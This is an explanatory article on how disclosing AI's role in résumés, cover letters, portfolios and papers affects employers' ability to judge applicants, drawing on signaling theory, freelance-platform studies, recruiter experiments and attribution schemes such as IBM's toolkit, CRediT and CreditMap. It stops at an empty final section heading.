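# Disclosing AI contributions in work records and its effect on labor market signaling

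## What a work record tells an employer

Disclosing AI contributions in work records means stating, next to a piece of work, that an AI system helped make it, and sometimes which parts came from the person and which from the system. A work record is anything an employer or client can inspect to judge someone's past work, such as a résumé, cover letter, portfolio, published paper, finished deliverable, or the change history of a software project. Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or pictures on request) now makes much of what these records contain. Some academic journals require authors to disclose its use, and some coding tools add the disclosure automatically. Freelancers and their clients are still working out what they should disclose to each other.

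People want AI use disclosed for many reasons, including copyright and honesty, but an employer wants to know whether one applicant is better than another. A statement about AI use serves that purpose only if it helps tell them apart. Economists explained how records can do this, and how they can fail to, about fifty years before ChatGPT was released.

### Why employers go by records

Employers mostly cannot see ability before they hire. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer commits to a wage, the new worker may take months to learn the job, and the contract may rule out renegotiating during that time. So the employer judges applicants by what it can see and by how earlier hires with similar records performed.

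If employers cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, they make everyone the same offer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the economics prize that Spence shared with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, explains the problem using Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one will pay only for average quality. Owners of sound cars may refuse to sell at that price, leaving only the defective cars, or "lemons", on the market. Able workers offered an average wage are in the same position as those owners.

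Spence's solution depends on differences in cost. Applicants can't change some visible attributes, such as age, but they can change others, such as education, by spending time or money. A changeable attribute works as a signal, an observable action or credential from which an employer can infer ability, when it costs able workers less than it costs others. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and *y* units of education cost the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The first group would spend *y*\* to gain 1, so its members don't get the education if *y*\* is above 1. The second group would spend *y*\*/2 to gain 1, so its members do get it if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's experience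 with the people hired keeps confirming the rule. The education in this example teaches nothing useful and sorts workers only because it is harder for some of them to get.

### A worked example

In a simple example, half of all job applicants are worth 100 to an employer and half are worth 60. Writing an application tailored to the job takes time and effort worth 10 to the more valuable applicants. It takes the others 50, because they have less relevant experience to draw on and need longer to work out what the job involves. The employer pays 100 to people who send a tailored application and 60 to people who don't.

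Able applicants send the tailored application because they net 90 with it and 60 without it. Other applicants don't send it because they would net only 50. This result depends only on the pay gap of 40 lying between the two groups' costs of sending the application, which are 10 and 50.

Then AI cuts the cost of a tailored application to 1 for everybody. At the old wages, anyone can net 99 by sending one, so everyone does. The employer discovers that applicants are now worth 80 on average and pays them 80. Nobody can stop sending tailored applications, because the employer still assumes that an applicant without one is worth 60. Spence had already described this outcome, in which a requirement remains stable even though everyone meets it and it conveys no information.

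Every applicant now nets 79, which is 11 less than before for the able and 19 more for the others. The employer breaks even, paying 80 for workers worth 80 on average, and applicants as a group are slightly better off because they spend less on writing letters. The harm appears when it matters who does which job, or when able workers can earn more elsewhere. If they could earn 85 elsewhere, they would have stayed when they netted 90 but will leave at 79, and the employer will be left with the workers worth 60, as in the used-car problem.

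Real markets have moved at least partly in this direction. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models spread, employers on the platform Freelancer.com would pay extra for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they would not.

The example makes an important simplification by allowing only one kind of letter, which an applicant either sends or doesn't. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, let workers submit as much AI output as they want to buy, and find that employers can still tell them apart. Purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones must meet, and unless AI is very cheap, the strongest end up working harder than before. Suppose AI lowers the cost of a tailored page in the example to 0.5 for the able and 1 for the others. An employer who insists on 41 pages deters the others, since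 they would spend 41 to gain 40. The able spend 20.5, about twice what the old letter cost them. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, uses a different model and similarly finds that AI assistance can leave people worse off overall, even when employers end up knowing exactly who is able, because the extra signaling uses up the savings.

Some kinds of work should also hold their value as signals better than others. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) splits effort into a mechanical part, which AI makes more productive for everyone, and a creative part, which is more productive for people with expertise. If AI boosts the mechanical part enough, people stop putting effort into the creative part, good results take everyone the same effort, and employers can no longer use results to tell people apart. They still can on tasks that require a lot of judgment. The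 paper's data come from nearly 1,500 scripts submitted to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, before ChatGPT existed. Stronger contestants used a clearly larger number of creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanical ones. This supports the split between the two kinds of effort, though it cannot show what happens once AI is strong.

### What a label would have to do

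A label could undo the damage only if the expected loss from lying were large enough. Suppose applicants can mark a letter "written without AI" at no cost, and the employer pays 100 for letters with the mark. A weaker applicant who uses AI and adds the mark anyway nets 99, compared with 60 for staying out, and so gains 39 by lying. The expected loss must exceed 39 to deter the lie. If checks catch one lie in four, each liar caught must lose more than 156, well over what the job pays.

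The label would work if checking were perfect. Cetemen and Ozdenoren model a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies AI output, as a rule under which employers pay only for work they can authenticate as the worker's own. If workers cannot sell AI output elsewhere, the market returns to its state before AI. In the example, the able go back up to 90 and the others back down to 60, so half of the applicants have a reason to resist the label. Cetemen and Ozdenoren treat perfect authentication as the upper limit of what real tools can do.

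Even a label that employers believe helps them judge ability only if AI use is related to ability. If every letter is truthfully labeled and able and less able applicants use AI equally often, the letters marked "AI" come from people worth 80 on average, and so do the unmarked ones. The employer learns how people wrote their letters but nothing about their ability. If instead half of the able applicants and nine in ten of the less able use AI, the marked letters come from people worth about 74 on average and the unmarked ones from people worth about 93, so the label helps the employer tell applicants apart. In a trade where the best people took up AI first, the label could instead indicate higher ability.

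These proportions would not stay fixed, either. Vaccari notes that if employers could observe AI use, the choice of how to produce the work would itself become a signal, so applicants would presumably choose with the employer's reaction in mind. In one well-known argument of this kind, called unraveling, if anyone can verify claims at no cost, everyone but the worst type of applicant discloses, because employers treat silence as a bad sign.

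### Ability without AI and ability with AI

An employer judging a person's ability may care about what that person can do without AI or what they can produce using AI tools.

The distinction would hardly matter if the people who work best alone always worked best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this with data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted the answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities were correlated (0.64 at the highest estimate), so the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. People who were good at inferring what the AI knew did better with it,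 but no better alone. AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by roughly 59%. As an illustration, the same reduction would shrink the difference between 100 and 60 in the example from 40 to about 16, leaving much less for any signal to reveal.

The language models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both far behind what people use now, and a multiple-choice quiz is very different from a job. The exact figures probably won't carry over, but the distinction between the two abilities seems more likely to.

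Whether an employer should look for ability with AI or without it depends on the job. Ability without AI matters where the worker can't use it, as for a surgeon during an operation or a barrister cross-examining a witness. It arguably also matters where the worker's task is to catch the AI's mistakes, and in junior posts that an employer treats as training for senior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study in which junior lawyers matched senior ones while they had AI help but showed no gain without it. That might not matter to a firm that wants good briefs this year, but it should matter to one that is training its next partners.

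Skill with AI is what to look for when everyone on the job has AI tools and the employer judges the output, as in much software development and routine drafting. According to Qiu and colleagues, Google is piloting interviews in which candidates fix broken code with an AI assistant while interviewers watch how they prompt it and how they check its answers. But in *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers and found them split over whether they prefer candidates who demonstrate AI skills. Some bar AI from interviews to see how well candidates work without it. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

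Finished work is awkward evidence of either ability. It obviously overstates what a person can do alone, and it can mislead about ability with AI as well, because the AI may have done the whole job. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, put this into a formula for tests that permit AI. Let *F* be the chance that a candidate can do the human part of a task, and *c* the chance that the AI's own answer would pass if the candidate simply pasted it in. Candidates who cannot do the human part paste, so the chance of a pass is

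*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

The result then carries only a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of the information about the person that it would carry if pasting never worked. With *F* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.8, *P* is 0.9 and about a ninth of the information remains. The same should hold for a portfolio piece, and an employer learns even less from a portfolio than from a test because people leave their failures out of it.

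Skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect skill at the job, as Qian and Yu (2026) illustrate in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* with the example of surgeons who have similar qualifications and experience. In their model, the more applicants differ in this résumé-polishing skill, the less an employer should rely on materials written for the application, and the more on credentials and work history. They assume that, among people with the same credentials, this skill is unrelated to job ability the employer can't observe. That is plausible for surgeons, but much less so for someone applying to write marketing copy with AI all day.

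### Disclosure, attribution and AI skill claims

People often confuse three kinds of statement about a worker's use of AI. Disclosure is a statement, by the worker or a tool, that AI contributed to a piece of work. Attribution also identifies which parts or tasks came from the person and which from the AI system. An AI skill claim is a statement that someone is good at using AI, whether or not they used it for the work in question.

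| Work record | Disclosure | Attribution | AI skill claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | "I used an AI tool to prepare this résumé." | "I wrote the text; an AI tool fixed the grammar and shortened it." | "Experienced in analyzing sales data with AI assistants." |
| Portfolio (a poster) | "Made with AI assistance." | "Concept and lettering are mine; an image generator made the background." | "I can get an image generator to follow a client's style guide." |
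| Deliverable (a market study) | "I used AI in preparing this study." | "I ran the interviews and wrote the advice; AI summarized the transcripts." | "I know these research tools well enough to repeat the study every month." |

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports a hiring experiment in which recruiters were more likely to invite applicants who listed AI skills, even when nothing backed up the claim. But such a claim is about the applicant's ability to use AI and doesn't show who wrote the cover letter. Disclosure shows that AI was involved but not how much, so a spell-checked report and a wholly generated one can end up with the same label. Attributing each part of the work to the worker or the AI has the best chance of restoring something like the old signal, because it can show an employer who did the part that is still harder for a weaker worker. In the market study, that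 would be the interviews and the advice.

An attribution can be very short. The newsletter writer Tom Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, ends a post about Galdin and Silbert's research with an "AI declaration": "I write all the words and think all the thoughts myself." Stafford then says that Google's Gemini checked spelling and grammar and answered one technical question about how the researchers had defined worker ability. Stafford also offers the prompts on request, so a reader who doubts the declaration has something to check.

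## How AI weakened written applications as evidence of ability

How much information a disclosure of AI use could restore to work records depends on how much AI has removed. Economists have measured this loss best for written applications, because freelance platforms record every application, who got the job, and how the work went.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where a client posts a task and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through this period, in November 2022.

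The researchers used a language model, Meta's Llama 4, to score how well each proposal fitted its job. The model answered nine questions about each proposal with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions are about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer has evidently read the post and understands how complex the task is. The other four are about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience, and count half as much. A proposal that is almost identical to another by the same freelancer scores zero on all the tailoring questions. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also scored, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

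Before ChatGPT, the average proposal scored about 5. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. The average bid was $149. This estimate compares freelancers with similar reputations, locations and response times. Clients were paying for the tailoring, since the general-quality questions had no detectable value by themselves.

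Tailoring seems to have mattered because it revealed effort. The platform records when a freelancer opens a job post and when they apply, and the average gap was only a minute and a half. The same freelancer wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer. Freelancers who had spent longer were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. This is a signal in Spence's sense, though the ratings cover only freelancers who were hired and are a rough measure of ability.

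By spring 2024, clients valued a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's tailoring score at about $15. Scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of each point had fallen by almost two thirds. The score also no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower.

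The proposals' scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so on this measure at least, AI didn't make them all look the same. Clients could still see which proposals fitted the job better, but a better fit no longer predicted who would do the job well. The time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted a good result nearly as well as before, but clients could no longer see it.

### A simulated market without the signal

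The before-and-after comparison cannot isolate how less informative letters affected who lost work, because the same data also reflect AI's effects on how freelancers code and which tasks clients send out. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of explicit assumptions about how people choose, with numbers fitted to the data. They could then rerun the model under different conditions.

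In the model, each freelancer has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Able freelancers find that effort easier. The proposal's tailoring score depends on effort and some luck. The client sees the price, the score and a few facts such as reputation and country, then hires whoever looks like the best value, or nobody. To fit the model, the economists estimated from real hiring decisions how price and effort changed the chance of winning, and assumed that freelancers had chosen the combination that served them best. Under that assumption, a freelancer who put in a lot of effort must have found it easy, so the economists inferred high ability.

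On these estimates, clients would pay about $52 for an extra standard deviation of ability. The proposal was their best guide to it, with a correlation of 0.55 between score and ability. Reputation, country and speed of reply together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

The economists then made writing free, so that anyone could send a perfect proposal and clients would ignore them all. The results are simulated, using data from before ChatGPT. Clients hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and the average winning bid falls by 5%. The changes are largest among freelancers for whom the job is costly to do:

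| Simulated change in hiring rate | Fifth with the lowest costs | Fifth with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able freelancers tend to need somewhat higher pay to make a job worthwhile, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. Once proposals no longer indicate ability, freelancers compete mainly on price, and able ones who need higher pay cannot bid low enough. Clients lose little, because lower prices make up for worse hires. Freelancers as a group lose about 4% of their gains from the market, even counting the effort they save on writing proposals.

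The 19% and 14% show how much hiring had depended on proposals. They are not a count of who has lost work since, because the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas clients in 2024 were still paying $15 for it. The simulation also holds everything else as it was in 2021 and 2022, including what a coder could produce without a modern AI assistant. The model infers ability from the effort people put into proposals rather than from measured performance on the job, so a mediocre coder who badly needed the work and wrote careful letters could count as able.

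### What happened when the platform handed out a writing tool

On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Only subscribers to the $8.95-a-month Plus plan or a higher plan could use it. Clients could not see who had access or which proposals the tool had written. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the launch to study about 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months.

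Freelancers' letters became more tailored by an average of 0.16 standard deviations when they had access to the AI tool, compared with the change among freelancers without access. That average includes the many letters written without the tool. Using it raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. People who had written generic letters gained the most, while those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average user. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so the comparison assumes that GPT-4's effect had settled by then.

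It is less clear whether the tool got anyone more work. Access raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the client) by 5.2%, from a base of about 7 in 100. But this result disappears if the two groups' callback rates were diverging even slightly for other reasons, and Cui and colleagues call it suggestive.

The effect on the whole market was much clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop came within the first month and was larger among clients who had hired on the platform before (51%) than among those who hadn't (29%).

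Freelancers who didn't use the tool also lost out. In letters written with it, tailoring lost about 70% of its power to predict a callback, so clients may have recognized some of them. In letters written without it, tailoring lost 36%. Some of those freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead, but anyone who wrote a careful letter without AI got less credit for it, because clients couldn't tell it from the others. This is the loss a believable label would be most likely to reverse.

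When choosing whom to chat with, clients instead put 22% more weight on a freelancer's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews. That weight didn't rise when they chose whom to hire. Relying more on reputation favors people with a history on the platform over newcomers. The share of jobs filled and completed didn't change, and neither did prices.

This may be compatible with the simulated 5% fall in winning bids, since tailoring had lost only about half of its link to callbacks and the data end five months after the launch. Steady completion rates are also consistent with worse matching, because someone who wasn't the best applicant can still finish a job well. If reputation predicts ability as weakly as Galdin and Silbert estimate, clients who rely on it are replacing a decent guide with a poor one. In their own data, the average winning bid fell by nearly 5% after ChatGPT's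 release, but this raw comparison also reflects every other change in the market.

Freelancers could edit the tool's draft before sending it, but most barely did. More than three quarters of the letters went out within a minute of the click. Freelancers who had written well before the tool arrived spent longer on the draft. When a freelancer spent about three minutes more than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the extra time may not have caused the difference, because people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

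### Two ways to measure tailoring

The two studies of Freelancer.com measure how tailored a letter is in different ways. Cui and colleagues count the words it shares with the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts, so a match on "WordPress" counts for more than a match on "project". The score runs from 0 to 1. It takes little computation and anyone can reproduce it, but a letter can score higher by repeating the job post. One letter from the tool, which began by reciting the client's request for a scrolling section on a WordPress site, scored 0.54, when the average before the launch was about 0.11. In the other study, Llama 4 scores letters on whether the writer understood the task, which is closer to what a client cares about, and the score directly penalizes recycled letters. But it depends on a language model's judgment, and language models wrote some of the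 letters.

Tailoring lost much of its value by both measures, so the result doesn't depend on either definition. Galdin and Silbert also tried word-overlap scores and found the same reversal, in which AI-written proposals that took more time tended to score lower. The agreement is weaker evidence about other labor markets, because both teams studied the same platform over partly the same months.

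### Recruiters at large firms

In *Labor Market Signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied entry-level jobs with ordinary employers. In spring 2024 they asked 137 job-seeking students who were close to graduating from two Dutch universities to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half had a short lesson in prompting and could use ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version, while the researchers blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the chosen firm graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

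ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations, though with so few students the effect is barely distinguishable from chance. The weakest letters improved most. The gains were in the introduction and closing, while recruiters' willingness to interview depended mainly on clarity and on the section where applicants explain why they want the job. Students asked ChatGPT for help with that section, but it didn't get detectably better. As for clarity, ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but used longer words and made the letters harder to read. Applicants with ChatGPT were not detectably more likely to get an interview.

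In 2024, the part of a cover letter that recruiters cared about most was still fairly hard to fake. That has probably changed, since ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old. Co-author Niccolò Zaccaria calls the results a conservative estimate for this reason in *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, an article in the newsletter of SUFE, a Shanghai university.

A second experiment tested what happens when recruiters know about the AI. The researchers hired 401 people who work in human resources, about two thirds of them in Britain and the rest elsewhere in Europe, to grade letters from the first experiment. One group knew nothing about ChatGPT's role. A second group knew that some of the letters were written with its help and had to guess which, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A third group knew exactly which letters were written with its help.

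Recruiters in the third group gave unaided letters higher grades than those in the second group did, and were more likely to want to interview the applicants who wrote them. Nearly all of this difference came from the best letters. The two groups graded the ChatGPT letters about the same. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward people for writing well unaided, and don't punish those who use AI.

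However, recruiters who saw exact labels graded the best unaided letters only slightly higher than recruiters who were told nothing, and the difference could easily be chance. Telling recruiters only that some letters had been written with ChatGPT made them less keen to interview the writers of those same unaided letters. So the labels may have helped good writers mostly by removing the suspicion that they had used AI, rather than by earning them credit for writing unaided. That would still be useful, since the recruiters believed that 61% of applicants use such tools. The result is also uncertain because there were only four top-quality letters, two of them unaided. And the experiment didn't separately measure how good the applicants would have been at the job, so it can't show that the labels led recruiters to better candidates.

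### When evaluators know and still do worse

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested evaluators' judgments against writers' actual experience. In 2023 they recruited 343 people, each with experience in only one of two fields, and had them write a pitch in both. Half were entrepreneurs, who pitched business ideas in retail and education. The others pitched themselves for jobs in fields such as data science and management consulting. Everyone wrote both pitches first without ChatGPT and then again with it. Then 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in these fields read eight pitches each, knowing which had used ChatGPT, and estimated how likely it was that the writer had worked in the field.

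ChatGPT made the pitches better on average, and more alike. Evaluators discounted the extra polish, putting the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. But they became worse at telling experts from people posing as experts, and Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also said they would pay about 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research, although no real money was involved.

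The size of the increase in errors depends on the measure. The 4% is a rise in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% comes from taking logarithms of the squared errors, which gives extra weight to changes among small errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose by about 1%, which could be due to chance. Evaluators were very close to the truth for 22% of the pitches written without ChatGPT and 19% of those written with it, but they were also badly wrong for 17% without it and 16% with it. They seem to have become less certain rather than to have made many more mistakes.

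Short pitches from strangers were weak evidence of expertise even before AI, so evaluators had little accuracy to lose. Their average squared error without ChatGPT was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

AI doesn't necessarily make such evidence worse. In the model behind the experiment, experts and bluffers become harder to tell apart if AI helps bluffers about as much as experts or somewhat more, and easier to tell apart if it helps experts much more. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped bluffers more. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and on one of the two measures evaluators judged these writers more accurately with ChatGPT than without. A plausible reason is that experts with weak English still know their field's terms and can use them to guide ChatGPT, while bluffers with weak English have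 neither the terms nor the fluency to do so.

Evaluators saw an accurate label of AI use on each pitch, which is the most important detail of the design for disclosure. The labels still did not restore the information that ChatGPT had removed, because they couldn't show which ideas were the writer's own. In the recruiters' experiment, a label could at least protect a good letter that someone had written alone. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that a bare label can help an employer choose among people who all used AI, which is increasingly common.

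### From one-off jobs to ordinary hiring

The strongest evidence comes from an unusual part of the labor market. A typical job in Galdin and Silbert's data takes a few hours or days, and the average proposal before ChatGPT was 89 words long. Applications that took 90 seconds to write were among the easiest for AI to imitate. The Dutch students' letters averaged about 430 words and dealt largely with motivation and character. Firms that hire people for years also hold interviews, call references and often set a probation period, so a worthless letter matters less to them than to a client who picks a stranger for a $100 task.

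In other respects, the Freelancer.com data probably understate the problem. Clients there could still use years of reviews, which someone applying for a first job doesn't have. Cui and colleagues expect the loss to be worse where such alternatives are missing. The platform also limits applications, to six a month for free members and 100 on the Plus plan, while most employers have no such protection. Even so, the average coding job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 before. An employer with twice as many letters to read, each less informative about its writer, has less time per applicant for interviews and references, which ordinary hiring is supposed to rely on instead.

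## Schemes for recording human and AI contributions separately

In the experiments with cover letters and pitches, evaluators learned whether each writer had used ChatGPT, but nothing else about how the text was written. Several groups have proposed ways to record more. Some have the worker fill in a form after finishing, and others use software that logs the work as it happens. A form is quick to read but relies on the worker's honesty and memory. A log is harder to fake, but a client with 60 applicants is unlikely to read 60 logs, and a log misses whatever the worker does outside the software.

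### IBM's survey of who deserves credit

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, IBM researchers He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 of the company's employees who had used generative AI to find out how much credit they thought AI deserves. Each employee imagined writing a work document with a partner. The partner was an AI system for a randomly chosen half of them and a colleague for the rest. The employees then chose who should count as the author in each of 18 cases, which ranged from the partner fixing the spelling to the partner writing everything.

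The researchers scored the answers on a scale from −3, where the employee is the sole author, to +3, where the partner is the sole author. At −2 the partner gets only an acknowledgment, at −1 the partner is a secondary author, and at 0 the two are equal authors.

| What the partner did | Average score for AI | Average score for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
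| Revised the structure | −2.10 | −1.56 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned notes and ideas into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Wrote all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

One of the 18 cases, in which the partner did nothing, tested whether people were paying attention. In 11 of the other 17, AI got clearly less credit than a colleague for the same contribution, and it never got clearly more. The gaps for new ideas and for turning notes into text could be due to chance. Even when AI wrote everything, the average employee kept some of the credit. In their comments, employees pointed out that a person had to start the work, prompt the AI and answer for the result.

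Employees with an AI partner rated the kind of contribution as more important (4.39 out of 5) than who took the initiative (3.95) or the amount contributed (3.87). Changes to content earned a partner more credit than changes to form, such as grammar or tone. AI also earned more credit for writing a complete text unasked (2.48) than for writing one on request (1.85).

These are opinions about fairness from people at one technology company who imagined themselves as the writer. They suggest how workers might fill in a form, but not what a client should conclude about the writer's ability. A worker who thinks AI deserves less credit than a colleague for the same paragraphs may report a smaller share for the AI without meaning to deceive anyone. This should affect answers to factual questions, such as who wrote the first draft, less than answers about shares.

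### IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit

IBM built these findings into the AI Attribution Toolkit, an online questionnaire that produces a statement to attach to a piece of work. According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, users answer three main questions: how much of the work they did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The statement comes in short and long forms and is modeled on the Creative Commons license, a standard notice creators use to tell others how they may reuse a work.

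A paper by He and colleagues gives "AIA model-name CeNc PAI Pm R 1.0" as a mock-up of the short form. AIA stands for AI attribution and is followed by the name of the AI model. Ce means that the AI edited content, and Nc means that it created new content. PAI means that the work is primarily the AI's, Pm that a person prompted the AI, and R that a person reviewed and approved its output. 1.0 is the version of the format. The long form gives the same information in sentences.

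An AIA statement is almost entirely about the AI. It tells readers that a person prompted and reviewed, but they have to infer the rest of the person's contribution from what the AI did. The gap is visible in He and colleagues' own paper, which carries the statement "AIA No AI 1.0" alongside a separate list of what each of the three researchers did.

IBM Research calls the toolkit a "first pass" and says it works on the honor system. Earlier, IBM's developers were supposed to tag code that came from the company's coding assistant, but many were reluctant to do it.

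### Icons and levels

Avery, Abril and del Riego (2024), in the law journal article *Attributing AI Authorship*, proposed a system that is simpler to read. It is also called AIA, for Artificial Intelligence Attribution, but is separate from IBM's. Writers pick badges that show the stages at which AI was involved, from research through writing to editing. A client who sees only the editing badge on a legal brief can infer that the lawyer did the research and wrote the argument, which the client could not infer from a general "made with AI" label. But the research badge could mean that AI was used for one quick search or for the whole search for precedents.

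Avery and colleagues wanted to reduce legal risk, manage public perception and encourage ethical behavior. Their examples come from law, scholarship and corporate statements. They ran an experiment on the badges and conclude that using them may improve public perception and lower legal risk. These possible benefits give companies a reason to use the badges, but a badge that makes readers think better of every author wouldn't help a client choose between two authors.

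The white paper *TAS-5* introduces the Transparent Authorship Standard, which has five levels of AI involvement and applies to anything from images and software to strategic planning. Using one scale for all trades makes work easy to compare, but the scale combines the kind and amount of help into one number, although the IBM employees cared about them separately.

The European Union's official icons are coarser still. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) lists three, which cover general disclosure, fully AI-generated content, and human work that AI has partly modified. They are meant to keep the public from being misled by deepfakes and by AI-written text on matters of public interest. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that text needs no label if it has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility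 for it. Such text can therefore go unlabelled even though an employer would want to know what the reviewer did.

### CRediT's human roles

Scientists have had a standard way of dividing credit among people since before ChatGPT. CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, has 14 roles: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. A paper's authors decide who had which roles, and readers usually see the result as a short paragraph near the end. According to *Contributor Roles Taxonomy*, authors can optionally mark each person's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting.

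Of these schemes, CRediT was the closest to being designed for employers. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organization, research teams had grown so large that the order of names on a paper no longer showed who had done what, which made researchers hard to assess. CRediT came out of workshops that began around 2012, and it became an American national standard in 2022.

CRediT roles may soon be easier to search. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers of scholarly papers, is adding them to its records, as Price (2026) reports in *A Look at the "Story of Crossref's Metadata Development"*. A hiring committee could then look up how often a candidate had done the formal analysis, instead of reading the contribution statement at the end of every paper.

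But CRediT has no way to record AI contributions. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), which suggests labeling AI's role in each segment of a text, notes that CRediT's designers had only human contributors in mind. If an AI agent did the formal analysis, the authors must either give that role to a person or leave it empty. They can mention the AI only elsewhere in the paper, such as in the disclosure statement that some journals require.

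The University of Waterloo's AID framework has authors list their AI use under headings for different tasks, such as data analysis and interpretation. One example is KPU's *AI Declaration Statement*, from a Canadian textbook. It records that ChatGPT turned some authors' text into tables, Claude drafted descriptions of diagrams, and people edited both. The entry for proofreading some chapters reads "AI (unknown)", apparently because nobody could say afterwards which system had done it.

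### CreditMap's nine AI roles

Bansal and Gangwani's *CreditMap* extends CRediT by adding nine roles for AI and replacing the contribution paragraph at the end of the paper with a log that software writes during the work. The software intercepts and records each request to a language model. The log follows PROV, a general standard for describing where something came from by identifying the things and activities involved and the people or programs responsible.

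The log is tamper-evident because each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who checks the log can tell. However, a worker who holds the only copy could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so a wary client would want someone independent to keep the latest one. The hashes also protect only what went into the log, and a question the worker typed into another chatbot on a phone would presumably never reach it.

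In Bansal and Gangwani's tests on 45 recorded work sessions, CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 for CRediT. Translating a session into CRediT lost 3.0 distinctions. These results are close to what one would expect from a longer list of roles.

The second test is more informative. It consisted of 250 questions about where parts of the work had come from, with known answers:

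| Information available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A bare statement that AI was used | 0% |
| CRediT roles | 18% |
| CreditMap roles | 68% |
| CreditMap roles and a timeline | 72% |
| Full CreditMap log | 94% |

Adding AI roles to the list accounts for most of the improvement, and the timeline by itself adds little. Bare disclosure scored zero, which shows how little information such a label contains. The questions were ones an auditor would ask about the history of the work, and nobody tested whether the log helped a reader identify the better researcher.

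In the third test, four language models acting as reviewers rated work with and without the log. The log raised their ratings of fairness in assigning credit by 3.31 standard deviations, of trust by 0.55, and of rigor, reproducibility and overall merit by 0.24 to 0.43. An effect of 3.31 is far larger than experiments on people usually find, and the models may have responded to cues about what the comparison was testing. Bansal and Gangwani treat the smaller effects as exploratory until someone repeats the test with human reviewers.

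### Agent Trace's record of each line of code

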